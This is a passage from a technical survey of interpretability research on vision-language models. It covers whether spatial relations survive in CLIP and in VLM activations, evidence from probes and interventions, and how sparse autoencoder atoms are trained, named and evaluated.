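Evidence of loss is clearer in CLIP's text encoder, the network that turns a caption into a vector. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, built captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them and those objects' attributes and relations. Most captions had five short sentences, such as "A walking giraffe is near a standing ostrich." They changed one colour or one relation, for example "on" to "beneath", and tested whether the caption's vector changed accordingly.

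Their score is called EICS, for evaluation-invariant concept stability. A linear probe first learns to predict the colour or relation from the vectors of the original captions. The researchers then apply it to the edited captions and count how often it predicts the new label:

EICS = *P*(prediction = new label) − 1/*n*

where *n* is the number of possible labels, which is 12 for colours and 16 for relations. A score of 0 is chance, and the maximum is 0.917 for colours and 0.938 for relations. As a baseline, they applied the same procedure to a "bag of words", a list of how often each word occurs in the caption. The table gives the results for the final layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. The averages come from five ways of splitting the data into training and test sets, but the researchers ran the nonlinear probe on only one of them.

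| Input and probe | Data | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear | Average of five splits | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Bag of words, linear | Average of five splits | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| CLIP, linear | One split | 0.292 | 0.066 |
| CLIP, nonlinear | Same split | 0.319 | 0.086 |
| Bag of words, linear | Same split | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Bag of words, nonlinear | Same split | 0.259 | 0.218 |

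With chance added back in, the linear probe found the new relation in about 13% of the edited captions when given CLIP's vector, compared with about 43% when given word counts. It can therefore recover far less about the relation from CLIP's vector than from an unordered list of words, though it recovers nearly as much about colour. The nonlinear probe did little better, so a simple nonlinear code is unlikely to explain the gap.

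Part of the gap comes from the test's design, because a five-sentence caption doesn't indicate which relation the label refers to. This also limits the score from word counts. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, word counts reached the maximum of 0.938 and CLIP reached 0.487. Treating near-synonyms such as "above" and "over" as one label raised CLIP's score on the full captions from 0.066 to 0.227, compared with 0.375 for word counts. CLIP's vector therefore loses much, but not all, of the information about the relation.

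Spatial information is lost on the way to the caption vector. At the relation word's tokens, the score was 0.930. CLIP takes the caption vector from a marker at the end of the text. At that marker, the nonlinear probe still scored 0.214 at layer 2, about the same as on word counts, but its score had fallen to 0.053 by layer 10.

A vector could also preserve the relation word without preserving which object is where, since "the cup is on the table" and "the table is on the cup" contain the same words. The researchers wrote 1,280 single-sentence captions and made a second version of each with the objects swapped. A probe on CLIP's vector distinguished original from swapped captions with 57.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Even this small improvement over guessing may partly reflect plausibility, because cups are on tables more often than tables are on cups.

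These findings don't apply to LLaVA-1.5's answers. LLaVA-1.5 takes only the image encoder from CLIP, and later tokens in its language model can attend back to the relation word. Its last prompt token scored only 0.115 for relations and 0.143 for colours, but the tokens of the edited words scored at least 0.86.

### An answer option that misleads the model

To show that a model fails to use spatial information, researchers need a case where it answers wrongly despite having the correct information when it chooses. Ma and colleagues looked for such cases in nine models, using 6,000 rendered pictures and multiple-choice questions. Each picture showed two objects, such as a sphere and a dog, and the questions asked about the spatial relation between them. To rule out a preference for option A, they counted a picture as solved only if the model answered correctly under every ordering of the options.

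They then selected cases in which a model could choose between two relations but failed when given a third. Each case is a combination of a model, a picture set, a true relation, a wrong option and an added option. The model had to have perfect accuracy with two options and lose at least 80 percentage points with three. This left 55 cases, from seven models, in which average accuracy fell from 100% to 2.2%. These cases are roughly the most extreme twelfth of the 648 combinations the design allows, so they don't measure how often VLMs fail this way.

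Adding "quartz", "violin" or "lantern" to the options instead of a relation lowered accuracy by only 16.7 points on average, so the longer list explains little of the fall. In 97.7% of the errors with an added relation, the models chose that relation. They also usually chose it over the true relation when the researchers offered only those two options, so accuracy was only 16.3%.

For each of the seven models, the researchers trained a linear probe on the last token's activations from 800 examples that the model had answered correctly. They then tested it on examples from other scenes that the model had answered wrongly, 7,443 in all. At its best layer, the probe recovered the true relation with an accuracy of 0.998, averaged across the models. Average accuracy was 0.137 for new probes trained with a white canvas in place of each picture, and 0.245 for probes trained on shuffled labels, close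 to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The last token's attention to the picture hardly differed between correct two-option runs and wrong three-option runs.

The interventions are harder to interpret. Copying the last token's activation from a two-option run into a three-option run restored the correct answer when done about 60% of the way through the language model or later. By that depth, the activation may already contain the choice itself, so this locates the decision but does not show that the model had ignored the relation. In InternVL2-1B, setting 100 activation values to zero at layer 5 raised accuracy from zero to over 80%. These were the values that differed most between an added relation and an irrelevant word. But zeroing them may simply make "behind" act more like an irrelevant word such as "violin", which rarely misled the models.

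Retraining provides better evidence that the image tokens contain the relation. Ma and colleagues retrained only the language models, leaving the encoder and projector unchanged, on pictures of a single pair of objects, a torus and a pyramid. Accuracy on the 55 cases, which involved other objects, rose from 2.2% to 91.7%. This does not show that the original language models worked out the relation and then ignored it, because a retrained model, like a probe, can learn to extract information that the original did not.

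### Near and far from an excavator

A model's answer can also depend more on which objects appear together than on where they are. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, made 355 pairs of pictures by pasting the same worker near an excavator and far from it in the same scene. Models had to label each picture HAZARD or SAFE. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered HAZARD for 74% of the far pictures, and InternVL3.5-8B did so for all of them.

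Zhou writes a model's score, the log-odds of HAZARD over SAFE, as

*S* = *b* + Δ*r* + ε

where *r* is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, *b* is the average score of the far pictures, Δ is the average rise when the worker moves near, and ε is the remainder. The model answers HAZARD when *S* is above zero. Qwen's *b* was 0.68 and its Δ was 0.62, so the average score was positive even when the worker was far away. InternVL's *b* was 8.03, nearly eight times its Δ of 1.03.

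Removing the worker reduced Qwen's rate of HAZARD answers to 11%. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised its score by 1.48, more than twice the effect of then moving the worker close. InternVL answered HAZARD for every picture without a worker, so the excavator and the prompt's wording were enough to produce that answer.

Linear probes on the language models' token-averaged activations separated near from far pictures with an AUROC of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.91 in InternVL. AUROC is the probability that a random near picture scores higher than a random far one, so 0.5 is chance. The models' own answer scores had AUROCs of only 0.68 and 0.63. Zhou tested the probes only on scenes excluded from their training data.

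Probes for the worker, the excavator and their relation were all correct in 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms. In another 47, the relation probe was wrong, and in 22 a probe missed one of the objects. The other 40 were harder to classify. This breakdown is only weak evidence that Qwen represented the spatial information but didn't use it, because the relation probe was right about three quarters of the time overall and would probably be right in most false alarms whatever caused them.

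Removing attention heads or single neurons did not selectively reduce false alarms, nor did steering against a "false alarm" direction. Some of these changes lowered all the hazard scores, which has the same effect as raising the threshold for answering HAZARD. Steering worked better when Zhou applied it only to pictures in which the relation probe placed the worker far away. In Qwen, the share of far pictures correctly called SAFE rose from 21.7% to 57.5%, while the share of near pictures correctly called HAZARD fell from 85.6% to 77.5%. Raising the threshold until near pictures reached the same 77.5% would have correctly labeled only 35.5% of the far pictures. Because the external probe decided when to steer, the gain confirms that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model's later layers can use it.

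### Is the probe reading what the model computes?

A probe may detect something that correlates with the relation in the test pictures but that the model never uses to answer. In the rendered scenes, a probe might predict that the sphere is left of the dog from the sphere's position in the frame alone. The probes' success at the first layer makes this plausible, since the model has done little processing by then that could compare the objects. In the construction pictures, workers far from the excavator may tend to stand near the edge of the frame, so a probe could estimate distance from the worker's position alone.

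Zhou also tested the relation probe on 140 unedited photographs, where it did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.521), although the object probes still worked. The relation probe may have learned something specific to the edited pictures. But the labels for the photographs came from human judgments about the excavator's reach, which depend on more than distance in the image.

Even a probe that reads the right signal may give the wrong direction for steering. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (*x* + *n*, *n*), where *x* is −1 for left and +1 for right, and *n* is noise that depends on the scene. Subtracting the second number from the first gives *x*, so an ideal probe has weights proportional to (1, −1). But the average activations for right and left differ by (2, 0), because only the first number contains the location. Steering with the probe's weights would also change the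 second number, which the model may use for something else.

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) compared directions computed from average activations with directions from probes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma 3 12B. They replaced the component for one colour in the image tokens with the component for another and asked the model what it saw. The directions from average activations changed the answer more reliably. The tests covered colours and combinations of colour and shape, not location, but they suggest that when steering along a probe's direction fails, the model might still use the same information through a different direction.

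The correlate objection is more serious for some claims than for others. A correlate is enough to show that a layer contains the information needed to answer correctly on a given set of pictures, but showing that the model worked out the relation and then overrode it requires evidence from the model's behaviour. Both studies provide such evidence. The models in Ma and colleagues' study could choose correctly between two relations for the same pictures on which they later chose the added relation. In Zhou's experiment, the hazard score was higher for the near picture in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. The layout therefore affected the models' outputs even where it didn't determine the answer.

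The most direct test is to intervene on the extracted component. Cui and colleagues did this with their probes' directions, and Kang and colleagues did it with spatial IDs. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Zhou showed that the relation probe's own direction can correct the errors they studied.

### Telling missing information from a missed signal

Failing to read information out of a layer doesn't prove that it is absent, because another method may succeed. Zhou also trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen's activations. In the layer where the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.82, the best single autoencoder feature for near and far reached only 0.548. A researcher who examined only individual features could have concluded that the model did not encode the relation.

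It is easier to test whether an activation lacks some information when we know how the next step uses that activation. CLIP compares the caption vector with the image vector through a dot product, so it can make little use of information that no linear readout can recover. Yet in SugarCrepe's relation test, which pairs the right caption with one whose relation has been altered, CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption 69.3% of the time. Some information about the relation must therefore remain in the vector, despite the low EICS.

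In some cases, it is unclear whether spatial information is missing or unused. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP answered the left/right/above/below questions at about chance level, but the encoder probes can't show why because their accuracy probably couldn't exceed 50%. On the unedited construction photographs, Qwen's answer score (AUROC 0.557) and the relation probe were both close to chance. The model may not encode the relation in those photographs, or the probe may not transfer to real photographs.

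These studies show that enough spatial information was present in three settings: LLaVA-1.5's answers about synthetic pictures, the 55 multiple-choice cases and the edited construction scenes. They also show that some was lost in CLIP's caption vector, but they leave the two cases above open. The evidence therefore settles whether information was lost in four of six settings. Researchers chose several of them because the failures were unusually clear, so the proportion may be lower for ordinary errors. The evidence does not show for any of the six that a vision encoder never encoded the layout.

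## Sparse autoencoders on image tokens

Zhou's linear probe did much better than any single feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but SAEs remain attractive because they need no labels. An SAE learns its own set of directions, or atoms, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. This process can miss location, either because the SAE has no atom for it or because the naming procedure misses the atom that encodes it.

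### From an activation to atoms and back

Training starts with a large collection of activations from one layer. For each activation *h*, the encoder computes one score per atom, and a sparsity rule σ sets most of the scores to zero:

*z* = σ(*E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

The decoder then adds up the remaining atoms in proportion to their coefficients:

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

Apart from the constant *b*, this is the sum that the linear representation hypothesis describes. Training adjusts the matrix *E*, the atoms *a* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². There are usually many more atoms than the activation has dimensions, often 8 to 32 times as many.

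SAEs differ mainly in their sparsity rule:

- The original rule, ReLU with an L1 penalty, sets negative scores to zero and adds λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ) to the error, so every active atom has a cost.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest scores. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated patch can use more atoms than a plain one.
- JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

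Suppose the activation at the cup's patch is (3, 4), the constants are zero, and there are four atoms of length 1: "cup" (1, 0), "white" (0, 1), "white cup" (0.6, 0.8) and "book" (0.8, −0.6). If the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom, the scores are 3, 4, 5 and 0. The L1 row below instead gives the coefficients that minimise the loss when λ is 1. A trained encoder would approximate these coefficients.

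| Rule | "cup" | "white" | "white cup" | "book" | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | (6, 8) | 25 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | (3, 8) | 16 |
| TopK, *k* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | (3, 4) | 0 |

With ReLU alone, the overlapping atoms represent the same content twice. The L1 penalty removes this duplication but shrinks the remaining coefficient from 5 to 4.5. TopK and JumpReLU avoid the shrinkage, though TopK with *k* = 2 must include an unnecessary atom.

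The activation also equals exactly 3 "cup" plus 4 "white", but that uses two atoms instead of the single atom "white cup". Sparsity therefore favours merging concepts that often occur together. An SAE could likewise represent a cup on the left either as "cup" plus "left" or as a single "cup on the left" atom, depending partly on how common such cups are in the training images.

A small reconstruction error also does not guarantee that the SAE preserves location. If which side the cup is on accounted for 0.5% of the variance in the activations, an SAE could discard that information and still explain 99.5% of the variance. One could check this by training separate location probes on the reconstruction *ĥ* and the remainder *h* − *ĥ*.

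### Whole images and patches

Some researchers train SAEs on one vector per image, such as CLIP's global vector. Each atom then has a single coefficient for the whole image, which might indicate that there is a surfboard but not where it is. The SAE can capture location only if the encoder includes it in that vector, and CLIP's training does little to encourage this.

Other SAEs take patch vectors. Applying one to all 400 patches of the picture of the table gives each atom a 20 by 20 grid of coefficients, which can be drawn over the picture as a heat map. The "cup" atom's map shows where the cup is, even if no atom stands for location. But the researcher has to arrange the coefficients by patch position, and loses the map if they keep only each atom's highest coefficient in the image.

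If the patch vectors encode position, a patch SAE can also have an atom for position itself, which might fire along the left edge of every image. The distance between two objects, such as a cup and a book, is harder to capture, because an atom can represent it only if an earlier layer has computed it and stored it in a single token.

A heat map can also highlight patches that don't contain what activated the feature. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained SAEs on 500 million patches for each layer of a CLIP encoder, then traced individual activations back to the image patches that contributed to them. A feature they call "Despair" fired most strongly on a patch of background floor, but the activation depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture, because attention had carried that information to the floor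 patch.

To check the tracing, they restored patches to a blank image one at a time. The atom's activation recovered faster when they began with the patches the tracing identified than with those where the atom fired most strongly. Among the first 100 atoms of each layer, they found few such non-local atoms before layer 9, but about 14% at layer 22, close to the depth from which LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch vectors. They judged this by eye, so 14% is a rough estimate. Several of the atoms represented abstract or combined concepts, including "three", which has no single correct patch.

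### Atoms for pictures and atoms for words

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that most SAE atoms fire mainly for images or mainly for captions, even though CLIP places both in the same space. They trained SAEs on whole-image and caption vectors from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, another image encoder. For each atom, they divided its average coefficient on images by the sum of its averages on images and captions, so an atom scores 1 if it fires only for images and 0 if it fires only for captions. In all four models, most atoms scored close to 0 or 1, and these atoms accounted for almost all of the total activation.

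The sparsity rule may exaggerate this separation. Image and caption vectors occupy different regions of the space, so an atom might score 0.52 on a picture of a surfboard and 0.48 on its caption. If the cut-off is 0.50, the atom fires only for the picture, although its direction barely distinguishes the two. When the researchers used the atoms' directions as classifiers, many were poor at separating images from captions. They also found pairs of atoms, one for images and one for captions, that pointed in similar directions and fired together on matching inputs. The image atom for surfboards, for example, was linked to a cluster of related caption atoms.

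Inside the language model, image tokens and text tokens pass through the same layers. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found examples in LLaVA-1.5 of atoms that responded to the same concept in images and text, but described the finding as preliminary. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) measured this overlap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 256 on both kinds of token, then had language models summarise what activated each atom in images and in text and judge whether the two summaries matched.

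| Layer | Atoms with an image and a text meaning | Image only | Text only | Share of the first group whose two meanings match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 17.8% | 5.0% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 18.5% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 27.2% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 27.2% | 7.2% | 30.8% |

Only 20–25% of interpretable atoms have the same meaning in images and text, a share calculated by multiplying the first and last columns. In a variant of the SAE that Liao and colleagues propose, one atom responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Anyone who named that atom from text alone would misread its activation on an image. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for CLIP, because here an atom counts as having both an image meaning and a text meaning if a language model could summarise its strongest examples in each, however rarely it fires for one of them.

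### Reading image tokens with a text dictionary

Researchers have already trained and labelled SAEs for several text models. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses these SAEs for images. The method connects a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model, as in LLaVA, and trains the projector between them with two losses. One penalizes wrong answers, and the other is the text SAE's reconstruction error on the image tokens, which pushes those tokens towards vectors that the SAE's atoms can rebuild.

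The extra loss made the text atoms much more informative about images. The researchers took the three strongest atoms in each layer, looked up their names on Neuronpedia, and asked another model whether at least one described something in the picture. With Gemma-2-2B, the match rate roughly tripled. Without the extra loss, the image tokens in Gemma came to resemble text tokens only in the last layers, and in LLaMA-3.1-8B they never did. The result shows that VLMs can be trained to be readable in this way, but ordinary VLMs may not be.

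Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most strongly activated a "cat" atom lay inside the box human annotators had drawn around the cat. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, it did in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, 70.2% for I-JEPA, another image-only encoder, and 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP did better with larger language models but remained well behind DINOv2.

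The CLIP result seems to conflict with Neo and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, keeps an object's content near the object. However, Neo and colleagues removed groups of tokens, while Kravets and colleagues looked only at the most active token. An object's own patches could hold most of the information the model needs even if a background patch has the highest activation, as with Han and colleagues' "Despair" atom.

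Kravets and colleagues also steered the model by subtracting an atom's direction from the tokens inside an object's box, or by adding another object's direction. A language model scored the new description of each of 100 photographs, giving 2 points if the edit worked without adding invented details, 1 if it worked but added some, and 0 if it failed. The table gives average scores for Gemma-2-2B.

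| SAE | Encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole images | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Trained on patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text SAE, projector trained to match it | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Text SAE, projector trained to match it | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Text SAE, projector trained to match it | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |

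The paper reports improvements of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement over the best image SAEs, but its method used DINOv2 while the SAEs used CLIP. When the new method also used CLIP, it scored below both image SAEs. The comparison with the ordinary DINOv2 projector is fairer because only the training loss differs, and it shows a large benefit.

Even the successful edits often had side effects. Of the 100 removals with DINOv2, 49 worked but caused the model to invent details. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting there. The researchers also only changed what was at chosen places and never moved an object from one place to another.

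A text dictionary can also describe only visual concepts for which the language model already has features, as Kravets and colleagues acknowledge. Their extra loss penalises whatever part of an image token the text atoms cannot reconstruct. If that part held fine layout or the exact shape of a contour, training could have removed that information, although they didn't test for this.

### How an atom gets its name

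An SAE's thousands of atoms are only numbered, so researchers usually have a language model propose names for them. For image atoms, this normally means turning images into words first. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) took a procedure that names atoms in text models and scores how well each name works, and adapted it to patch SAEs on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using photographs of birds and other objects.

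After training the SAE, they cut each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had LLaVA-1.5 caption each cell separately. They prompted it to describe the texture, shapes and colours visible in the "close-up image". They then averaged each atom's activations within each cell, which gave every caption a matching average activation for each atom.

To name an atom, they took the ten images with the highest average activation. They gave a Gemma language model the captions and activations for five of these images, with the activations rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and asked it to infer their shared concept. To test this explanation, they gave it to the model with the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and had it predict the activation in each of the 160 cells. The atom's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

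Gemma's explanation for one atom was green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. It scored well, at 0.76, even though it didn't cover a cell of blue sky and cloud in the five images used for naming. That cell had an activation of 6, higher than the 5 for a cell of grass.

Part of the reason may be that the test mixes strongly activating images with random ones. In the published extract, the first six cells have activations of 4 or 5, while the last five have 1 or 2. A model that recognised only the type of scene could get a good correlation without predicting where in the image the atom fires.

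Suppose an atom fires at 10 in the leftmost column of every image and at 0 elsewhere. Its average is the same for every image, so the choice of ten "top" images would be arbitrary. The captions describe isolated cells without giving their positions. The captions are numbered, and every fourth one would have a high activation, but the published prompt doesn't mention a grid, and its examples of features to look for are shape, texture, colour and object part. Gemma would probably name whatever was on the left of those five pictures. Its predictions for new images would then be close to useless, and the atom would score near 0. If the model had been given each cell's column and the explanation "leftmost column", the atom could have scored 1.

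Contours could disappear in a similar way. If a cup's outline runs through four cells, the captions might mention four curved edges, but none would describe the closed outline. Texture is more likely to be preserved because the prompt asks for it, though a caption such as "striped" loses the stripes' direction and spacing. These losses are inferred from the procedure, which Chiaburu and colleagues did not test on atoms known to encode position or outline. They do say that captioning may be lossy and that most of the terms in Gemma's explanations were generic. In one configuration, shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about 0, which confirms that the score depends on the captions' content.

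Giving the naming model the image itself avoids some of this loss. Liao and colleagues covered all the patches where an atom was inactive and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what the rest showed. Another model then summarised the answers. This gave 98.8% of atoms at layer 5 a usable name, compared with 66.4% when a VLM summarised several images at once. The active patches stay in their original places, so the VLM could in principle detect that they are always on the left.

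But Liao and colleagues also preferred example images whose active patches coincided with one coherent region, such as a single object. For an atom that represents "left side", this would favour pictures in which one object fills the left side, so the atom might well be named after that object. This is also an inference they did not test.

### What the quality scores measure

To check their score against human judgment, Chiaburu and colleagues asked 21 people to do the same two tasks and kept the answers of 16. The participants saw the images directly, with activations simplified to low, medium and high. They named two atoms, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted activations for 20 images. Gemma's and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87) across the 14 images on which a correlation could be computed.

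Gemma also did better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. The study suggests that captions are good enough for easily named atoms like these two, but it can't show how the score behaves for atoms that are hard to put into words.

The researchers then compared their score with six standard measures of SAE quality across 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset. The next table shows four of the seven measures, averaged over the nine combinations for each type of SAE. Matching pursuit picks the best-fitting atom, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this 100 times. *R*² measures reconstruction. The monosemanticity score is meant to show whether an atom has a single meaning. It measures the similarity between images that activate the atom.

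| SAE | Atoms active per patch | *R*² | Monosemanticity | Naming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 50% | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three reconstruct the activations about equally well, but matching pursuit has the best naming score and the worst monosemanticity. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the standard measures correlate neither with one another nor with their score. This is slightly too strong, because three of the 21 pairs correlated strongly. These were the pairings of three measures: the share of active atoms, the greatest similarity between any two atoms, and the distance from atoms to real activations. Two of these correlations had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected.

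The disagreement about monosemanticity may come partly from the formula. As Chiaburu and colleagues write it, the score is

(1 / *n*(*n* − 1)) Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ

summed over all pairs of different images, where *a* is the atom's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s* is the similarity of the two images. Consider an atom that fires fully on ten nearly identical images out of 1,000 and not at all on the others. Only 90 of the 999,000 ordered pairs contribute, so its score is at most 0.00009. An atom that fires fully on all 1,000 images gets 0.2 if their average similarity is 0.2. This version of the score rewards atoms for firing often, which would explain why the sparsest SAE does worst on it.

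The ReLU and TopK SAEs are also a poor test of the method. Each has 12,288 atoms, and 20% of them, about 2,460, are active for a patch vector of 384 or 768 numbers. Their low naming scores are therefore weak evidence about SAEs that use a few dozen atoms at a time.

### Random dictionaries and annotated concepts

With enough directions to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much of an SAE's apparent success can be reproduced with random atoms. In the text model Gemma-2-2B, the study compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose decoder stayed frozen. The frozen SAEs explained only 43% of the variance, while the trained ones explained 85%. But the single best atom for detecting a concept scored 0.67 in the frozen SAEs, close to the 0.72 in the trained ones. The gap was larger for editing the model's behaviour, where the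 frozen SAEs scored 0.56 and the trained ones 0.72.

The same study compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by looking at the images that activated rare atoms. Some trained atoms in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than the random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison was visual, so it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

Other results favour trained SAEs more clearly. Olson and colleagues looked for SAE atoms in DINOv2 that matched categories in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts. For each atom, they found the smallest category containing all the image classes on which it fired, then calculated the share of that category's classes that activated it. Of 491,520 SAE atoms, 479 fired on more than 99% of the classes in their category, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors. In layer 36 alone, 90 atoms fired on every class in a category with several classes,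 such as whales or woodwind instruments. Still, 479 is only about one atom in a thousand, and the test covers kinds of object but not how they are arranged.

Papadimitriou and colleagues respond to another common objection, that training an SAE twice gives different atoms. Atoms matched between SAEs trained from different random starts had an average similarity of only 0.16. But 512 of the 4,096 atoms accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and for those the similarity was 0.92. Common concepts such as "red" were stable, while rarer ones such as "yaks" often changed between runs. This answers the objection well for the most active atoms, but a location signal that contributes little to the total activation might be among the unstable ones.

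*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) tested SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 against human-labelled concepts. It looked for up to three atoms that together detect a concept. Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have a striped belly, and one atom fires on 60 of the striped birds and 20 others. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed birds and false alarms, is 0.67. If a second atom detects 25 more striped birds and adds 5 false alarms, the pair scores 0.81. Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain a match by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

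They also edited photographs to change one thing at a time, such as making a bird's solid breast spotted or removing one kind of object from a scene. If the "spotted" atoms start firing in 40% of the edited pictures and the "solid" atoms stop firing in 30%, the test's score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on this test, well below trained SAEs. The monosemanticity scores of the three hardly differed.

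By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which introduced the monosemanticity score, reports that the score agrees with human judgments in a large study. The two findings are compatible because a measure can rank individual atoms sensibly but fail when averaged over a whole dictionary. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was not designed to be averaged this way.

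However, all four types of trained SAE that Klotz and colleagues tested on CLIP matched the bird attributes much less well than a linear probe on the same vectors. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits, especially with TopK. A probe can combine thousands of small contributions, while the matching test allows only three atoms, so information may be present in the SAE's coefficients without a dedicated atom. The same could be true of the near/far relation that Zhou found with a probe.

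None of the edits moved an object, but the method would extend easily to pairs of pictures that differ only in whether a cup is to the left or right of a book. If a linear probe detected the change but no small group of atoms did, the vectors would contain the cup's location in a form that reading atoms one by one would miss.

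## Continuous concepts and dictionaries of subspaces

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each atom a single number, which suits a concept that can be more or less present, such as "striped". It works less well for a bicycle's heading, which is always present but varies in direction. A model might represent such a quantity as a position on a curve or surface in activation space. Researchers call this curve or surface a concept manifold. An SAE can reproduce a manifold accurately even though no single atom reveals it.

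### Why a concept might curve

Headings of 359° and 1° are nearly the same, so a model that gives similar headings similar activations has to arrange those activations in a closed loop. The direction of sunlight varies both in compass direction and in height, from the horizon to directly overhead, so the possible directions form a dome-shaped surface.

Horizontal position in an image doesn't loop, so a model could represent it along a straight line. A later layer that takes a dot product and applies a threshold could then separate left from right, but it couldn't pick out the middle. Bending the line lets a linear readout make more distinctions. For example, if the model places left, middle and right at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), a threshold on the second coordinate isolates the middle.

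*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) argues that image representations should have more of this continuous structure than text representations. The yellow of a banana varies from one photograph to the next, while the token "yellow" always starts as the same vector. This is a reason to look for manifolds in VLMs, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

The evidence from text models is more direct. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B many versions of sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", changing only the value. They plotted the activations at layer 19 using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Days of the week formed a loop, years a helix and colours a bowl, while temperatures and ages lay roughly along a line. Moving an activation step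 by step between the average activations for neighbouring temperatures smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot". The researchers note that they only assume these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

### One circle in three dictionaries

Take again a model that stores a bicycle's heading θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). The heading is one number, but the circle occupies two dimensions. An ordinary SAE has non-negative coefficients, so an atom can push the reconstruction only forwards along its own direction. Four atoms along the positive and negative axes can still reproduce every heading exactly, with at most two active at a time. (Three atoms at 120° intervals would also be enough.)

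An SAE could instead have twelve atoms, one every 30°, and use only the nearest. The heading is never more than 15° from an atom, so the error is at most sin 15°, or 0.26, of the vector's length. A third option is to treat the plane as one unit, a block of two directions, each with a signed coordinate.

| Dictionary | Most units active | Largest error | Code for a heading of 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
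| Four atoms along the axes | 2 atoms | 0 | 0.71 of "0°" and 0.71 of "90°" |
| Twelve atoms, 30° apart | 1 atom | 0.26 | 0.97 of "30°" (or of "60°") |
| One two-dimensional block | 1 block | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) |

Sparsity pushes an SAE towards the twelve atoms. If headings are evenly spread, using one of the twelve at a time still explains 97.7% of the variance, with half as many active atoms as the four-atom code. An L1 penalty also favours the larger dictionary. At 45°, the four-atom code's coefficients add up to 1.41, while the twelve-atom dictionary reproduces the same point exactly from its 30° and 60° atoms, with coefficients that add up to 1.04.

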